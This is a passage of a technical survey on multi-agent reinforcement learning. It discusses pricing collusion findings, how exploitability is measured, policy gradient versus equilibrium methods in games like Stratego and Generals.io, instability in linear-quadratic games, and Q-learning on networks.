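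Many researchers have argued that if simple algorithms can collude, those with neural networks will be more dangerous, as *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The results so far are mixed. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), two popular methods learned to charge more than the competitive price. One was a deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. The other was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), however, PPO sellers moved towards the one-shot equilibrium, whether products were identical or different. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that deep reinforcement learning reached cooperative prices in some runs, but leaves open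 whether such trial and error resembles what pricing software does in real markets.

### Measuring exploitability in large games

The largest two-player zero-sum games that researchers have tackled often involve hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. In such games, each player has an information state, which consists of everything that player has observed so far, instead of a state that both players see. A policy gives action probabilities for each information state.

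Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as the amount that a perfect opponent would win on average if it played half of its games in each seat:

exploitability(π) = ½ [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

J is player 1's expected payoff. The result is half the duality gap. Computing it requires an exact best response, which means going through all the information states.

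When the game is too large for that, a researcher can train a new opponent against the frozen policy, as Littman did in his soccer game. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and the bound is uninformative if the opponent loses, since exploitability is never negative. An upper bound requires a guarantee against every possible opponent, which playing matches cannot provide.

Matches between learned policies can be misleading too. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock beats, on average, anyone who plays scissors more often than paper, yet has the highest possible exploitability. Exact tests on tiny games avoid this problem, but Rudolph and colleagues object that they measure the wrong skill. A learner in a small game such as Leduc hold'em returns to the same few information states and needs precise probabilities there, whereas a learner in a large game must play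 sensibly in situations it has never met.

### Equilibrium methods against ordinary policy gradients

Self-play with an ordinary learning algorithm tends to cycle in games with hidden information, for the same reason as in matching pennies. Researchers therefore adapted methods with convergence guarantees to neural networks. Fictitious play trains a best response to the average of all past policies. Double oracle keeps a collection of policies, finds an equilibrium of the game in which players choose among them, and adds a best response to that equilibrium. Both methods solve a whole reinforcement learning problem at every iteration. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which minimises regret separately at each information state, usually needs fewer iterations, but its neural versions either learn from very noisy samples or explore inefficiently. For all these methods, the convergence guarantee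 applies to an average or mixture of the policies, not to the latest network.

Regularised Nash dynamics aims to make the latest policy converge. It penalises players for moving away from a reference policy, which makes learning settle, and then uses the resulting policy as the next reference. DeepNash, a 2022 system for the board game Stratego, combined this method with a neural network. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash won nearly every match against earlier Stratego programs and ranked third among expert human players on the Gravon platform.

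Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, uses a similar penalty in a single update. In each information state, the new policy is the π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

Here q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and KL measures how far one policy is from another. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, such as uniform play, and the third limits the step size.

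In matching pennies with a uniform reference, each update multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²) / (1 + αη).

| Pull towards reference, α | Step size, η | Change in distance per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | grows by 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | grows by 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | shrinks by 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | shrinks by 0.5% |

Large steps are therefore safe only with a strong pull. In most games a strong pull also biases the result, as entropy bonuses do, so the pull must eventually weaken and the steps must shrink with it.

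Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO and similar policy gradient methods already contain the same three components. They raise expected reward, include an entropy bonus, and limit the size of each update. Yet earlier studies had reported that these methods did badly in games with hidden information. One possible reason is that researchers had set the entropy bonus too low, because single-agent problems need a much smaller one.

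Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of information states. The games include a version of liar's dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Their comparison covered 350 settings and 7,000 training runs and took 345,000 hours of processor time. Regularised Nash dynamics and the neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation did not outperform the three ordinary policy gradient methods: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent.

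Because the measure is exact, this is much stronger evidence than tournament results. It shows that well-tuned policy gradients are at least competitive in these games, but it doesn't prove that they converge. The games are also far smaller than Stratego, where nobody can run the same check.

### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players. It learns by policy gradient self-play, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and reducing both during training. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out the candidate moves, and improves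 its policy for that decision. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial efforts had cost millions.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match was a harder test than an ordinary contest because Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that he knew would not adapt to him, and he earned more money for better results. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against participants.

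These results show that strong human players could not exploit the program within a few dozen games. They do not establish a limit on how much a perfect opponent could win, and a machine trained for months against the frozen program might find weaknesses that a person would miss.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used even simpler methods for a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. They trained their network for seven days on four graphics processors, using plain policy gradient self-play with a reward only for winning or losing. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

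The deployed version used a moving average of the network's parameters, which consistently played better than the latest parameters. Many convergence theorems also involve averaging, but they do not explain this improvement, because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their policies. The evidence is again a win rate, and the second-strongest result, 64%, makes it more plausible than in the Stratego match that a dedicated opponent could find a winning strategy.

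### Policy gradients that move away from equilibrium

Success in zero-sum games says little about games with mixed interests, where policy gradients can fail even in simple problems. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied a standard model from control theory. The state z is a list of numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and all players push on it at once:

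z(t + 1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + B_N u_N(t)

Each player tries to keep the state z near zero using small control inputs uᵢ, and its cost is quadratic in both. Players may weight the components of the state differently, so their interests can conflict. Each player uses a linear policy uᵢ = −Kᵢz, where Kᵢ is a matrix, and updates Kᵢ by gradient descent on its own cost.

This method finds the optimum when there is only one player. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that with several players, all gradients vanish only at Nash equilibria, so the players can't get stuck anywhere else. But an equilibrium can be a saddle point of the learning process, which attracts players from some directions and repels them in others. Players who start at random points near such an equilibrium will almost surely move away from it.

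In one of their examples, the equilibrium has four characteristic rates: 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. With a step size of 0.05, each update multiplies the first component of the players' distance from equilibrium by 1 − 0.05 × 10.88 = 0.46, so that component quickly disappears. It multiplies the third by 1.0105, so that component doubles about every 66 updates. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't prevent it. The mixed equilibrium of the coin-matching game is also unstable, but its players can move to a better one. In a linear-quadratic game whose only equilibrium is unstable, the players have no other equilibrium to move to.

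Mazumdar and colleagues tested how often equilibria are saddle points in random two-player games with two state variables. For each setting of the costs and controls, they drew 1,000 matrices A, computed an equilibrium with a separate method, and checked numerically whether it was a saddle point. Between 0% and 25% of the equilibria were saddle points, depending on the setting. They found none when they fixed the costs and varied how the second player's control affected the state, so the frequency of saddle points depends heavily on the structure of the game.

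They also ran the learning process in two of the bad games and in one three-player game. The players ended up in cycles, and in the two-player games the average of their policies didn't approach the equilibrium either. The 25% figure counts games where players would avoid the equilibrium the test examined, but these games can have several equilibria, so in some of them players may reach another.

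### Q-learning on networks

Many interactions involve large groups in which each member deals only with a few neighbours. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, studied Q-learners with softmax policies who play a one-shot game with each neighbour over and over. They analysed a continuous-time version of the learning process and proved that it converges to a unique smoothed equilibrium if the players' temperatures are high enough. The required temperature depends on the network:

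T > ½ σ g

Here σ measures how far the players' interests coincide. It is zero in zero-sum games, where any positive temperature is enough. The number g is the largest number of neighbours any player has. If every pair plays the same game, a smaller number can replace g in some networks.

Suppose 100 players each play the coin-matching game with their neighbours, winning 1 for a match and losing 1 otherwise. Then σ is 4. If the players form a ring, each has two neighbours, and any temperature above 4 is enough, however many players there are. If every player plays every other, the temperature has to exceed 198.

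Learning is stable at such temperatures, but the players in the ring then choose heads or tails with equal probability. Although this is an exact Nash equilibrium, it earns them nothing, and they could all win every time by choosing heads. For other games, Hussain and colleagues give an exact formula for how much a player could gain by deviating from the smoothed equilibrium. They use it in a procedure that repeatedly lowers the temperature of the player with the most to gain, until learning stops converging. This procedure needs a central coordinator.

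*Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and Chen, 2026) added changing states. In its main experiment, 100 independent Q-learners sit on a grid and play a prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and raises the neighbour's by 5 if the pair is in a rich state or 1.2 if it is in a poor one. The next state is rich with probability 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.3 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.8.

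The learners came to cooperate with probability close to 1 in both states. Geng and colleagues derived equations for the distribution of Q-values in the population, and the predicted curves closely matched the average of ten simulations. This confirms that the equations describe the learning process when step sizes are small. The comparison doesn't test whether the outcome is an equilibrium, and they report no best-response check.

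If everyone cooperates, the rich state is worth 3.8 more than the poor one. A player who defects once gains 0.5 immediately but lowers the chance of a rich state by 0.5, which reduces their expected future payoff by 0.8 × 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.52. The loss exceeds the gain in both states, so full cooperation is a stationary equilibrium. Full defection is another, since a lone cooperator loses 0.5 without changing the chance of a rich state. When Geng and colleagues made the two states equally good, full cooperation was no longer an equilibrium, and the learners did not cooperate.

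The learned Q-values cannot be right, however. With correct values, cooperating would look only 1.02 better than defecting even among agents that always cooperate, and the softmax rule, at the experiment's temperature of 1, would cooperate less than 74% of the time. The learners cooperate with probability close to 1, so they must greatly underestimate what defection earns. This is probably because they almost never defect once cooperation looks better, so they never correct their early, low estimate.
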